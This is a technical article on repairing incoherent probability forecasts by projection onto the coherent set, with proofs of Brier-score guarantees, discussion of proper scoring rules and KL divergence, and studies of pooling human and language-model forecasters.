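Minimizing the largest change in any single answer, which is the distance that corresponds to the arbitrage profit, also gives (0.45, 0.45), but it often leaves ties. Suppose the list also contains an unrelated forecast of 0.70. Moving that forecast anywhere between 0.65 and 0.75 would not increase the largest change, which is already 0.05. Minimizing squared distance leaves the forecast at 0.70 and always has exactly one solution, because if two coherent lists were equally close, the list halfway between them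 would also be coherent and would be closer.

### Why total squared error falls whatever happens

Let v be the list of correct answers, coded 0 or 1, and let q be the projection of p. Write |x|² for the sum of the squared entries of a list, and x·y for the sum of the products of matching entries. Since p − v = (p − q) + (q − v),

|p − v|² = |p − q|² + |q − v|² + 2(p − q)·(q − v).

The last term can't be negative. To see why, move from q a small fraction t of the way towards v. This changes the squared distance from p by

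2t(p − q)·(q − v) + t²|q − v|².

If the first term were negative, it would outweigh the second for small enough t, and the new point would be closer to p than q is. But v is a corner of the coherent set and q belongs to the set. The set is convex, so every point between them is coherent too, and none of those points can be closer to p than the nearest coherent point. Therefore

|q − v|² ≤ |p − v|² − |p − q|².

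Projection lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the forecasts, whichever outcome occurs. In the election example, that squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

| Result | Total squared error before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more (both events happen) | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| Wins by 1% to 5% (only the broader event happens) | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.105 |
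| Falls short of 1% (neither happens) | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

The reduction is larger in the middle row because the original forecasts gave the less likely event the higher probability, and a moderate win is the only result in which one event happens and the other doesn't.

The proof requires only that v be coherent. The true probabilities are coherent too, so projection also brings the list as a whole closer to them. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) states the theorem in this form for agents built from several language-model components. It also checks the effect of a numerical solver stopping slightly short of the exact answer. With the default settings of OSQP, a common solver, the remaining exposure to a Dutch book is at most 0.000014 at unit stakes.

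The guaranteed reduction in the Brier score can be very small when the answers are already nearly coherent. If the arbitrage profit is d, some coherent list lies within d of every answer, so the average squared distance moved, and therefore the guaranteed reduction, is at most d². For a profit of 0.002, about the average for GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, the guaranteed reduction is at most 0.000004. For a profit of 0.2, about the average for Mistral Small 3.2, it could be as large as 0.04, which is substantial for models with Brier scores near 0.2. The actual reduction may be much larger than the guaranteed one, as in the middle row of the table, but nobody can know that in advance.

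The theorem's guarantee applies to projection, which moves all the answers to the nearest coherent point. Jev's Brier score got worse after marginalization, which instead discards the direct answers and rebuilds them from others, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem.

### A single forecast can get worse

Yuan and colleagues use the election example to warn about projection. If the true probabilities are (0.50, 0.40), moving to (0.45, 0.45) halves the error in each forecast. If they are (0.40, 0.30), the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse. The total squared distance from the truth still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. The second forecast's expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.2325, while the first's rises from 0.24 to 0.2425.

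The campaign manager will book the hall only if the first forecast is above 0.45. The repaired forecast is exactly 0.45, so the manager doesn't book. That decision is right if the true probability is 0.40 and wrong if it is 0.50, and the manager can't determine which is the case from a guarantee about total error.

Projection can reduce the total squared distance of a list of forecasts from the truth while making most of the individual forecasts worse. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example with forecasts of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 for three events of which exactly one must happen. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, projection to (0.5, 0.5, 0) improves the second forecast but worsens the first and third. The total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.17 to 0.14, but the total absolute distance rises from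 0.5 to 0.6.

Kato proves that, without recorded outcomes, no method can change the answers to one chosen question and guarantee that their expected Brier score won't get worse. This holds even if the method uses the answers to all the other questions, the logical relations between the questions, and any pattern in how the answers vary. The only exceptions are questions about events that are certain or impossible.

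The proof relies on a possible state of the world in which the chosen answers are already perfect. In the election example, the candidate might have a 0.40 chance of a large win, a 0.60 chance of falling short, and no chance of a moderate win. Nothing in the two forecasts rules this out. The first forecast would then be exactly right and the second wrong, and replacing 0.40 with any other number g would raise the expected Brier score on the first question by (g − 0.40)². But if the chances of a large win and of falling short were both 0.50, the second forecast would be exactly right. Since logic alone can't establish which possibility is true, any change to either forecast risks making it worse.

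This explains why projection is certain to improve the score for a whole list of questions but not for any particular question on it. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover a score computed on only some of the questions. Yuan and colleagues added related questions before projecting the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system, but scored only the original ones. The Brier score fell by 2.79%, an improvement the theorem did not guarantee.

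Evidence about which answers are more reliable can improve a repair, and the simplest way to use it is to weight the squared changes. If the first election forecast gets three times the weight of the second, both move to 0.425. The guarantee then covers only the weighted total, in which the first question's squared error counts three times. The ordinary total would rise from 0.61 to 0.661 if the candidate won by at least 5%. The weights therefore help only if they reflect real differences in reliability. Kato notes that Kong and colleagues obtained a guaranteed improvement for one forecaster by going beyond coherence and assuming that a second forecaster was calibrated.

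Calibration error is easier to reduce than the Brier score, but reducing it doesn't always make the answers more useful. Kato points out that replacing all the answers to a question with their average never increases its calibration error. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, and both are correct. Giving 0.5 every time would keep it perfectly calibrated but raise its expected Brier score by 0.0625, because the answers would no longer distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones.

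### Other scoring rules

The guarantee does not depend on the Brier score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can minimize their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Absolute error is not proper, because someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 but only 0.47 from saying 0.65.

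De Finetti (1974) proved for squared error that every incoherent list of probabilities has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty under every outcome. Dennis Lindley extended the result to many other scores in 1982, but in his version the forecasts became coherent only after a mathematical transformation, which made the result difficult to interpret. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007; journal version 2009), Predd, Osherson and colleagues removed the transformation and proved the result for any continuous proper scoring rule.

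In their example, one event implies another, and a forecaster gives the narrower event 0.95 and the broader one 0.55. The coherent forecasts (0.60, 0.90) have a lower total squared error in all three cases:

| What happens | Forecasts (0.95, 0.55) | Forecasts (0.60, 0.90) | Projection (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only the broader event | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
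| Neither event | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

The last column, added here for comparison, is also better than the original in every row, and neither coherent list beats the other in every row. Projection is therefore one of many choices guaranteed to improve on the original. Its advantage is that it stays closest to what the forecaster said.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for squared error, with a more general measure of distance. Predd and colleagues define φ(x) as minus the penalty that a forecaster expects when they believe x and say x. For a proper score, φ is strictly convex, so its graph lies above each of its tangent lines. The Bregman divergence from x to y is the height of that gap at y:

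d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

For the Brier score, this works out as (y − x)². For any proper score, the penalty for saying x when the outcome is y equals d(y, x) plus a constant that doesn't depend on x. A lower total divergence from the outcomes is therefore the same as a lower total penalty. If q is now the coherent list that minimizes the total divergence d(q, p), then for every coherent v,

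d(v, q) ≤ d(v, p) − d(q, p).

This is the earlier inequality with divergences in place of squared distances. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 need a separate argument because the logarithmic score can then be infinite.

Predd and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other list scores at least as well as a coherent one under every outcome. Some probability distribution fits the coherent list exactly. Under that distribution, any different list has a higher expected penalty, so it must do worse under at least one outcome. Once the probabilities are coherent, logic alone therefore can't guarantee further improvement.

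Their theorem assumes that the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) covers scores computed from the whole list at once, and explains that later proofs reach the same conclusion under much weaker conditions.

### Squared distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence

For the logarithmic score, the Bregman divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the events:

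D(q, p) = Σᵢ [qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) ln((1 − qᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))].

KL divergence measures the extra logarithmic penalty a forecaster should expect for reporting probabilities p when the true probabilities are q. Squared distance and KL divergence give almost the same repair for the election forecasts, but their repairs can differ sharply when a forecast is near 0 or 1.

| Stated probabilities | Broken rule | Squared distance | KL divergence |
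|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.50 | The first event contains the second | 0.450, 0.450 | 0.4495, 0.4495 |
| 0.01, 0.20 | The first event contains the second | 0.105, 0.105 | 0.048, 0.048 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | Exactly one of the three must happen | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| 0, 0.4 | The events are complements | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 1 |

In the second row, minimizing squared distance gives the ordinary average of the forecasts, while minimizing KL divergence averages their log odds. A forecast of 0.01 means odds of 99 to 1 against, which is much more definite than 0.20, so the KL result is closer to 0.01.

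The third row shows why the distance should match the score. Minimizing squared distance lowers the third forecast to zero. If the third event happens, this repair still reduces the total squared error but makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. The KL repair keeps the third forecast at about 0.06 and lowers the total logarithmic penalty from 4.14 to 4.06. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that a single projection can guarantee an improvement under a whole family of divergences only if restrictive conditions hold.

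KL divergence has a serious weakness, which the last row illustrates. Raising a stated probability of zero by any amount makes the divergence infinite, so the repair keeps a mistaken zero whatever the other answers are. Real models can easily produce such zeros. Jev, for example, gave the correct category "banking" a probability of zero when asked about an electricity bill. If a model gives zero to both an event and its complement, every coherent answer has infinite divergence. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) therefore sets out conditions under which exactly one nearest coherent list exists.

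The order of the two lists also matters, because D(q, p) and D(p, q) differ. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* also considers D(p, q), which allows a stated zero to be raised. For the last row it gives (0.3, 0.7), the same as squared distance. But the proof by Predd and colleagues requires the coherent list to come first, so its guarantee for the logarithmic score doesn't automatically apply to D(p, q).

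Squared distance is the natural choice for forecasts scored by the Brier score. KL divergence makes more sense when the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 matters, as it does for rare disasters, provided that nobody has rounded a small probability down to zero.

### The faces of the coherent set and the beliefs of language models

So far the coherent set has been a collection of averages of its corners. One can also describe it by its flat outer faces, called facets, each of which corresponds to an inequality. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* characterizes the facets for a given set of events. Take the three questions "A", "B" and "A and B". The correct answers can be (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1), and these four corners form a triangular pyramid with four facets:

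- P(A and B) ≥ 0
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)
- P(A and B) ≤ P(B)
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1

The second and third inequalities are the nesting rules that people broke in the Linda experiment. The fourth is easier to overlook. Forecasts of 0.7 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for "A and B" satisfy the first three inequalities, but the left side of the fourth comes to 1.1, which is 0.1 over the limit. The projection moves each forecast by a third of that excess, to 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333. A bettor can also use each broken inequality to choose which tickets to buy and sell. Here the bettor sells one ticket on A and one on B, and buys one on "A and B".

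The same paper applies these ideas to finding out what a language model believes. Researchers can ask a model for its probabilities or use a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. The probe's readings for a statement, its negation and its combinations with other statements should form a coherent list. If they don't, the distance to the coherent set measures how badly they conflict, even when nobody knows which statements are true. But a probe that tracked what a typical author would write, instead of what the model believes, could also be perfectly coherent.

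### Why the general problem is hard

Projection is fast when there are few enough possible outcomes to list. The running time of the method in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* is proportional to the number of combinations of true and false answers that can occur. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no statements have more than a billion such combinations. Projection becomes difficult when the list also includes logical combinations of these statements.

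A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, because projection is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1 to each of several logical conditions, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". These probabilities are coherent exactly when some assignment of true and false to the basic statements satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A projection algorithm would solve it too, since it would leave the probabilities unchanged exactly when they were coherent.

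A common response is to enforce only the rules for small groups of statements. Suppose three jurors each vote guilty or not guilty, and a forecaster says that each pair of jurors has a 0.9 chance of disagreeing. Any two of these forecasts are coherent together. But with only two possible votes, at most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the three probabilities should add up to at most 2, and they add up to 2.7. Projecting all three together lowers each to 0.667, while a method that checks only two forecasts at a time changes nothing.

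Enforcing only some of the rules misses some improvements, but it still guarantees that total squared error can't rise. Removing rules enlarges the set of permitted answers, but the set is still convex and still contains every possible outcome, so the same proof applies. Dragonevskiy proves a connection between these partial rules and bettors with limited abilities, so a forecaster with limited computing power can aim to be safe against a limited class of bettors.

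Conditional probabilities cause a different problem, because their coherent answers don't form a convex set. Suppose a list contains P(B), P(A given B) and P(A and B), where the third must be the product of the first two. The lists (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) are both coherent, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), is not, because its third entry would have to be 0.25. The nearest coherent list may therefore not be unique, and the proof no longer works. Asking for P(A and B) instead of P(A given B) is safer, because it keeps the problem within the coherent set described above.

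### Wrong logical relations

The guarantee also depends on entering the right relations between the events. Suppose a forecaster gives each team a 0.3 chance of winning a football match, leaving 0.4 for a draw. If the person running the projection forgets about draws and enters "exactly one team wins", the projection changes both win forecasts to 0.5. If the match is then drawn, the total squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.50. The proof does not apply here because the actual outcome, in which neither team wins, is not one that the entered relation allows.

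Kato found the same danger in a simulated audit. A predictor of two labels, A and B, was calibrated and coherent, but the audit's rules left out a third label, C. As a result, the audit produced a false finding that the predictor was miscalibrated by at least 0.2. Dropping the doubtful rule removed this finding. Leaving out a true relation only weakens a repair, but adding a false one can make good forecasts worse, so it is safer to leave out a relation that is in doubt.

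This matters most when a language model writes the related questions. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write negations, chains of nested events, and sets of events of which exactly one must happen. An LLM judge then removed those whose logic was wrong. In the test data, the judge rejected one of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains and 35 of 404 sets. Sets failed most often, at almost 9%, probably because a model can easily overlook a possible result or let two results overlap. They then checked 50 approved examples of each kind by hand and found no errors, though the true error rate for any one kind could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

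## Combining many incoherent judges into one coherent forecast

Experts or language models consulted as a panel often disagree with one another as well as giving incoherent answers, and they may not all answer the same questions. In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi addressed all three problems at once with what they called the coherent approximation principle.

The obvious approach, averaging the answers to each question, can fail. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, shows how, using an example of three judges who each skip one question. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the result of applying the principle.

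| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each judge is coherent, but the averages give "A and B" a higher probability than B. Asking only about logically unrelated events would avoid this but discard useful knowledge. An analyst may have no view on technology shares but still know how they move with exchange rates.

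### The coherent approximation principle

Let xᵢₖ be the probability that judge i gives to event k, and let qₖ be the panel's probability for that event. The principle is to

minimize Σ (qₖ − xᵢₖ)² over all coherent lists q,

where the sum runs over every answer that any judge gave. This is a projection, except that several judges may pull the same probability in different directions.

The principle amounts to averaging the answers to each question and then projecting the averages, with each question weighted by the number of judges who answered it. This is because, if Nₖ judges answered question k and their average was x̄ₖ, their part of the sum equals Nₖ(qₖ − x̄ₖ)² plus a term that doesn't depend on qₖ. In the table, every event has two answers, so B and "A and B" both move to 0.15, the midpoint of their averages. If ten judges had answered B with the same average of 0.10, both probabilities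 would have been about 0.117. When all the judges are coherent and answer every question, the result is the ordinary average.

There is also a statistical argument for the principle. If the answers come from one coherent list of probabilities, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same variance, then the principle gives the coherent list that makes those answers most likely. But judges who rely on the same newspaper, or models trained on much the same text, don't make independent errors, and the principle still gives each of them full weight.

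### Repairing a few forecasts at a time

To avoid listing every possible outcome, Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a randomized search, which took hours on a panel of moderate size. Predd and colleagues replaced it with a much faster method, based on the fact that people usually judge simple combinations of events:

1. Average the answers to each question.
2. Form small, overlapping groups of related events, such as "A and B" together with A and B.
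3. Project the forecasts in one group onto the coherent set for that group alone, and leave all other forecasts as they are.
4. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated numbers. After the last group, return to the first, and stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose the averages are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.8 for C, 0.4 for "A and B" and 0.5 for "B and C", with equal weights. In the first group, B and "A and B" both move to 0.3. In the second group, B is now 0.3 and "B and C" is 0.5, so both move to 0.4. The first group is still coherent, since "A and B" at 0.3 is less than B at 0.4, and the procedure stops.

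Because each step is a projection, no round increases the total squared error, and a user can stop after any of them. But the method doesn't always find the nearest coherent list. In this example, the nearest list gives B and both combinations 0.367. Taking the groups in the opposite order would have given 0.375 for B and "A and B", and 0.35 for "B and C". A variant called Dykstra's algorithm corrects for this by keeping track of earlier adjustments. Neither version enforces rules that involve more events than any one group contains.

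### Accuracy gains in five panels

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five existing sets of human forecasts. MBA students at Rice University had forecast the performance of stocks in 2000, and other Rice students had forecast economic indicators in 2001. Two groups of basketball enthusiasts had each forecast a Houston Rockets game, and Houston homeowners had answered questions about local property prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 randomly drawn combinations of two events, such as "A and not B". The table gives the average judge's Brier score under four treatments.

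| Panel | Judges | Original forecasts | Each judge repaired separately | Ordinary average | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First Rockets game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second Rockets game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

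Repairing each judge separately reduced the Brier score by 9% to 19%. Pooling the judges coherently reduced it by 16% to 31%, and the result was 3% to 14% better than ordinary averaging. The theorem guarantees that the repairs can't make these scores worse, so only the size of the gains is informative. The gains look less impressive when compared with a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. The original stock forecasts were worse than that, and even the pooled ones were only slightly better.

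The largest gain over ordinary averaging was for stocks, probably because so few judges had answered the same question. The stock panel had 30 basic events, which allow about 2,600 combinations of the kinds used, but the judges gave only 1,128 forecasts of them. Most combinations therefore had one answer or none, so there was little to average, but the coherent approximation can still use the answers to related questions.

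A second measure of accuracy, slope, is more revealing because the theorem doesn't cover it. Slope is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Repairing each judge separately raised it in all five panels, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the Houston questions. The repaired forecasts thus distinguished true events from false ones better, which is evidence that repair did more than make them consistent. In four of the five panels, slope was lower after pooling than after separate repairs, so the further fall in the Brier score probably came from making extreme forecasts more moderate.

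The fast method was almost as accurate as an exact solution. For individual judges in the stock panel, its Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for the exact solution and 0.276 for simulated annealing. Pooling all 1,598 stock forecasts took about ten seconds on a computer of the time. However, the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the five panels together covered only 70 basic events. A 2008 journal article, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, presents the method as a generalization of averaging that lets experts choose which questions to answer.

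### Whether to repair or pool first

The coherent approximation principle pools the judges' answers and then repairs the result. One could also repair each judge's answers first and then pool them. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks when the order matters. In his example, two influenza experts each give one probability that the next pandemic will occur in 2019 and another that it won't. Amira gives 0.5 and 0.1, and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6.

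Under squared distance, the repair adds the same amount to both of a judge's numbers. Amira's become 0.7 and 0.3, Benito's become 0.3 and 0.7, and the averages are 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging the original numbers first gives 0.35 and 0.35, and repairing these also gives 0.5 and 0.5.

Another common repair is normalization, which divides both numbers by their total. Amira's numbers become 0.83 and 0.17, and Benito's become 0.25 and 0.75. Normalization minimizes a version of KL divergence that leaves out the terms for an event not happening. The full version used earlier would give Amira 0.75 and 0.25.

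| Pooling rule | Repair | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Squared distance | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Ordinary average | Normalization | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Geometric average | Normalization | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.44 |

The middle row depends on the order because normalization changes how much each judge counts. Amira's numbers add up to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8, so normalizing first scales Amira's up more. The order doesn't affect a geometric average, which multiplies the judges' numbers and takes a root, because the scaling multiplies both results by the same factor and the final normalization removes it.

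The agreement in the first row can break down when there are three or more possibilities, because a repair that minimizes squared distance may have to stop a probability at zero to keep it from going negative. Suppose one judge gives three mutually exclusive possibilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another is certain of the third. Repairing first gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while pooling first gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Repairing first has the lower squared error if the third possibility occurs, and pooling first has the lower error otherwise, so we can't tell from logic alone which order is more accurate.

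Geometric pooling has a different weakness, which is that an event's pooled probability can change when other outcomes are merged. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to a pandemic in 2019, a pandemic in 2020 and neither, and another assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their geometric pool gives "neither" a probability of 0.257, but if the question merges the two years into one outcome, the probability becomes 0.25. An ordinary average gives 0.3 in both cases, so it is safer for lists that mix broad and narrow events.

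Someone who already has a reason to prefer one pooling rule can use these results to identify the repair that goes with it. Pettigrew doesn't claim that the results show which rule is correct.

### Giving incoherent judges less weight

So far we have given Amira and Benito equal weight, although Amira's answers are further from coherence. If incoherence is a sign of carelessness or ignorance, giving Benito more weight could improve the combined forecast. This requires no record of past forecasts, since we can compute each judge's incoherence from their answers alone.

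A simple scheme gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by the squared distance from their list to the nearest coherent list. The squared distance is 0.08 for Amira and 0.02 for Benito, so Benito gets four times the weight. This lowers the pooled forecast for a pandemic in 2019 from 0.50 to 0.38. The formula needs a small constant added to the distance, because otherwise one perfectly coherent judge would get all the weight.

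Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tried weighting on a much larger panel. About 16,000 people had given nearly half a million probability estimates, about 30 each, for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. The researchers added two measures of a judge's likely credibility to the fast version of the coherent approximation principle. Weighting significantly improved accuracy over the unweighted version, and the running time was similar. But with so many estimates, even a small gain can be statistically significant. All the estimates also concerned one election, in which the results in different states tend to move together, so the weighting might have worked partly because of which side won.

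*Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* (2011) tested two other refinements on the same data, and both improved on the unmodified principle. One lets the user hold certain constraints fixed during the repair, and the other corrects for psychological bias in the judges' estimates.

In two studies reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters for extra probabilities related to the event of interest, so that they could both repair each forecaster's judgment and decide how much weight to give it. At best, the combined method was 30% better than a simple average, a gain that reflects the repairs as well as the weights.

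The extra questions also helped with people who say 0.5 when they mean "I don't know". A single answer of 0.5 could come from ignorance or from careful thought. But if the same person also gives 0.5 to each of two rival possibilities, the three answers add up to 1.5, which suggests ignorance.

Incoherence is a useful sign of error when both have the same cause, such as guessing, haste or random noise. Potash and Andrews and Sarkar found that greater incoherence also tends to go with larger errors in language models.

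Weighting judges by coherence fails when a judge is coherent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, who is perfectly coherent and would get the largest possible weight. A panel member who derives every estimate from one bad number would get the same weight.

Weighting judges by coherence is also unfair to those who answer more questions, since they have more chances to be incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions in one prompt, so the weights could also reflect how the questions were asked rather than what the judge knows.

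Even when coherence is a reliable signal of accuracy, it can be given too much influence over the weights. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, weights based on the inverse square of the arbitrage profit would count the most coherent model more than 9,000 times as much as the least coherent, although the best and worst Brier scores differed by only about a tenth. When some outcomes are already known, learning the weights from them is better.

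### Pooling forecasts from several language models

Most recent research on pooling language models has concentrated on accuracy. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters, though on only 31 questions. The reason that pooling helps is an identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use to explain their results:

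squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

If two models assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the square of each model's 0.1 distance from the average forecast, so pooling does not reduce the error when models always agree.

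Aitchison and colleagues tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination used two forecasts from a specially trained version of GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed most from the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where saying 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues work at a forecasting company. They chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are uncertain.

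The gain from averaging forecasts can be very small. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which compares seven models on football matches, averaging the models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model, because the forecasts were nearly the same.

Pooling rules fitted to past outcomes can forecast better than a plain average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 prediction-market questions. He fitted two rules, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. Both had lower Brier scores than every individual model and all the standard averages, and the simpler logistic regression did about as well as the neural network. A fair test needed the newer questions, because the leading models' apparent advantage over small ones shrank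 from 35.8% to 8.9% when he used only those, which suggests that some models' training data included answers to the older ones.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They compared 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups and used half of the data to learn a weight for each member of a pair. In 11 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best single model on the other half. But only 28% of the 1,121 pairs did so, and identifying them required the test results. With a plain average instead of learned weights, 6% of pairs matched or beat the best model.

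None of this makes the pooled forecasts coherent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns against confusing consistency across related questions with numerical aggregation. An ordinary average of coherent forecasts is coherent if every model answers every question and keeps the same weight on every question. If the models are incoherent, their average usually is too, as with Amira and Benito's 0.35 and 0.35. Averaging may cancel errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove errors that the models share.

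Other pooling rules can turn coherent forecasts into an incoherent one. Suppose three models divide their confidence among three rival candidates as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The median for each candidate is 0.2, so the medians add up to only 0.6. Peng and colleagues' learned weights don't have to add up to 1 either. If two coherent models had weights of 0.5 and 0.4, their pooled probabilities for an event and its complement would add up to 0.9. Such a rule can improve the score on each question and still leave the answers open to a Dutch book.

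The remedy is to project after pooling. For judges who answer the same questions and count equally, the two benefits add up. Let x̄ be the list of average forecasts, q its projection and v the list of correct answers. Combining the identity above with the projection guarantee gives

|q − v|² ≤ average |xᵢ − v|² − average |xᵢ − x̄|² − |x̄ − q|².

The second term on the right is the gain from disagreement, and the third is the guaranteed gain from repair. Amira and Benito's total squared errors average 0.63, whether or not the pandemic comes in 2019. Pooling reduces this by 0.085 and repair by another 0.045, which leaves 0.50. For models that rarely disagree but are incoherent in the same way, most of the guaranteed gain would come from repair.

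## Having a language model reconcile its own forecasts

Projection moves both election forecasts to 0.45 because it weights them equally. A language model can provide information about which forecast is more reliable. It can write down the evidence behind each one, and its internal state may contain information that the stated number leaves out. Developers can also train it on questions with known answers. Methods that use this extra information can move one forecast more than the other, but most give up projection's guarantee. They also need a way to keep the answers informative, because a model can satisfy the complement rule by giving every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5.

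### Reading the reasoning behind each forecast

In the election example, the forecaster might have reached 0.40 by thinking about rivalries within the candidate's party, and 0.50 by looking at polls and the economy. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read both lines of reasoning before giving new numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 adds related questions to each original one, as described earlier, which gives groups of about seven.
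2. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately. It can search the web, but only for pages from before the question's release date, and not on prediction-market sites. It returns a probability, a short explanation, factors for and against, and the main uncertainties.
3. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions in the group, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning.
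4. For each question, the smaller model predicts "yes" or "no". The revised forecast is its probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on earlier questions to minimize

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency.

The distance is the average squared change. The inconsistency term averages the penalties for broken rules. If the forecasts for an event and its complement add up to 1.10, the penalty is the square of the excess, or 0.01. For nested events, the penalty is five times the excess itself, so the election forecasts have a penalty of 0.50. The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the researchers had no recorded outcomes for the others.

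They tested the method on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, all released after both models' training data ended. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, and the two groups counted equally. The method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares the method with simpler ones and with versions that lack one component.

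| Method | Brier score | Complement and partition violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the inconsistency term | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Ordinary average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
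| GPT-5.1, without fine-tuning, in place of the smaller model | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the numbers | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

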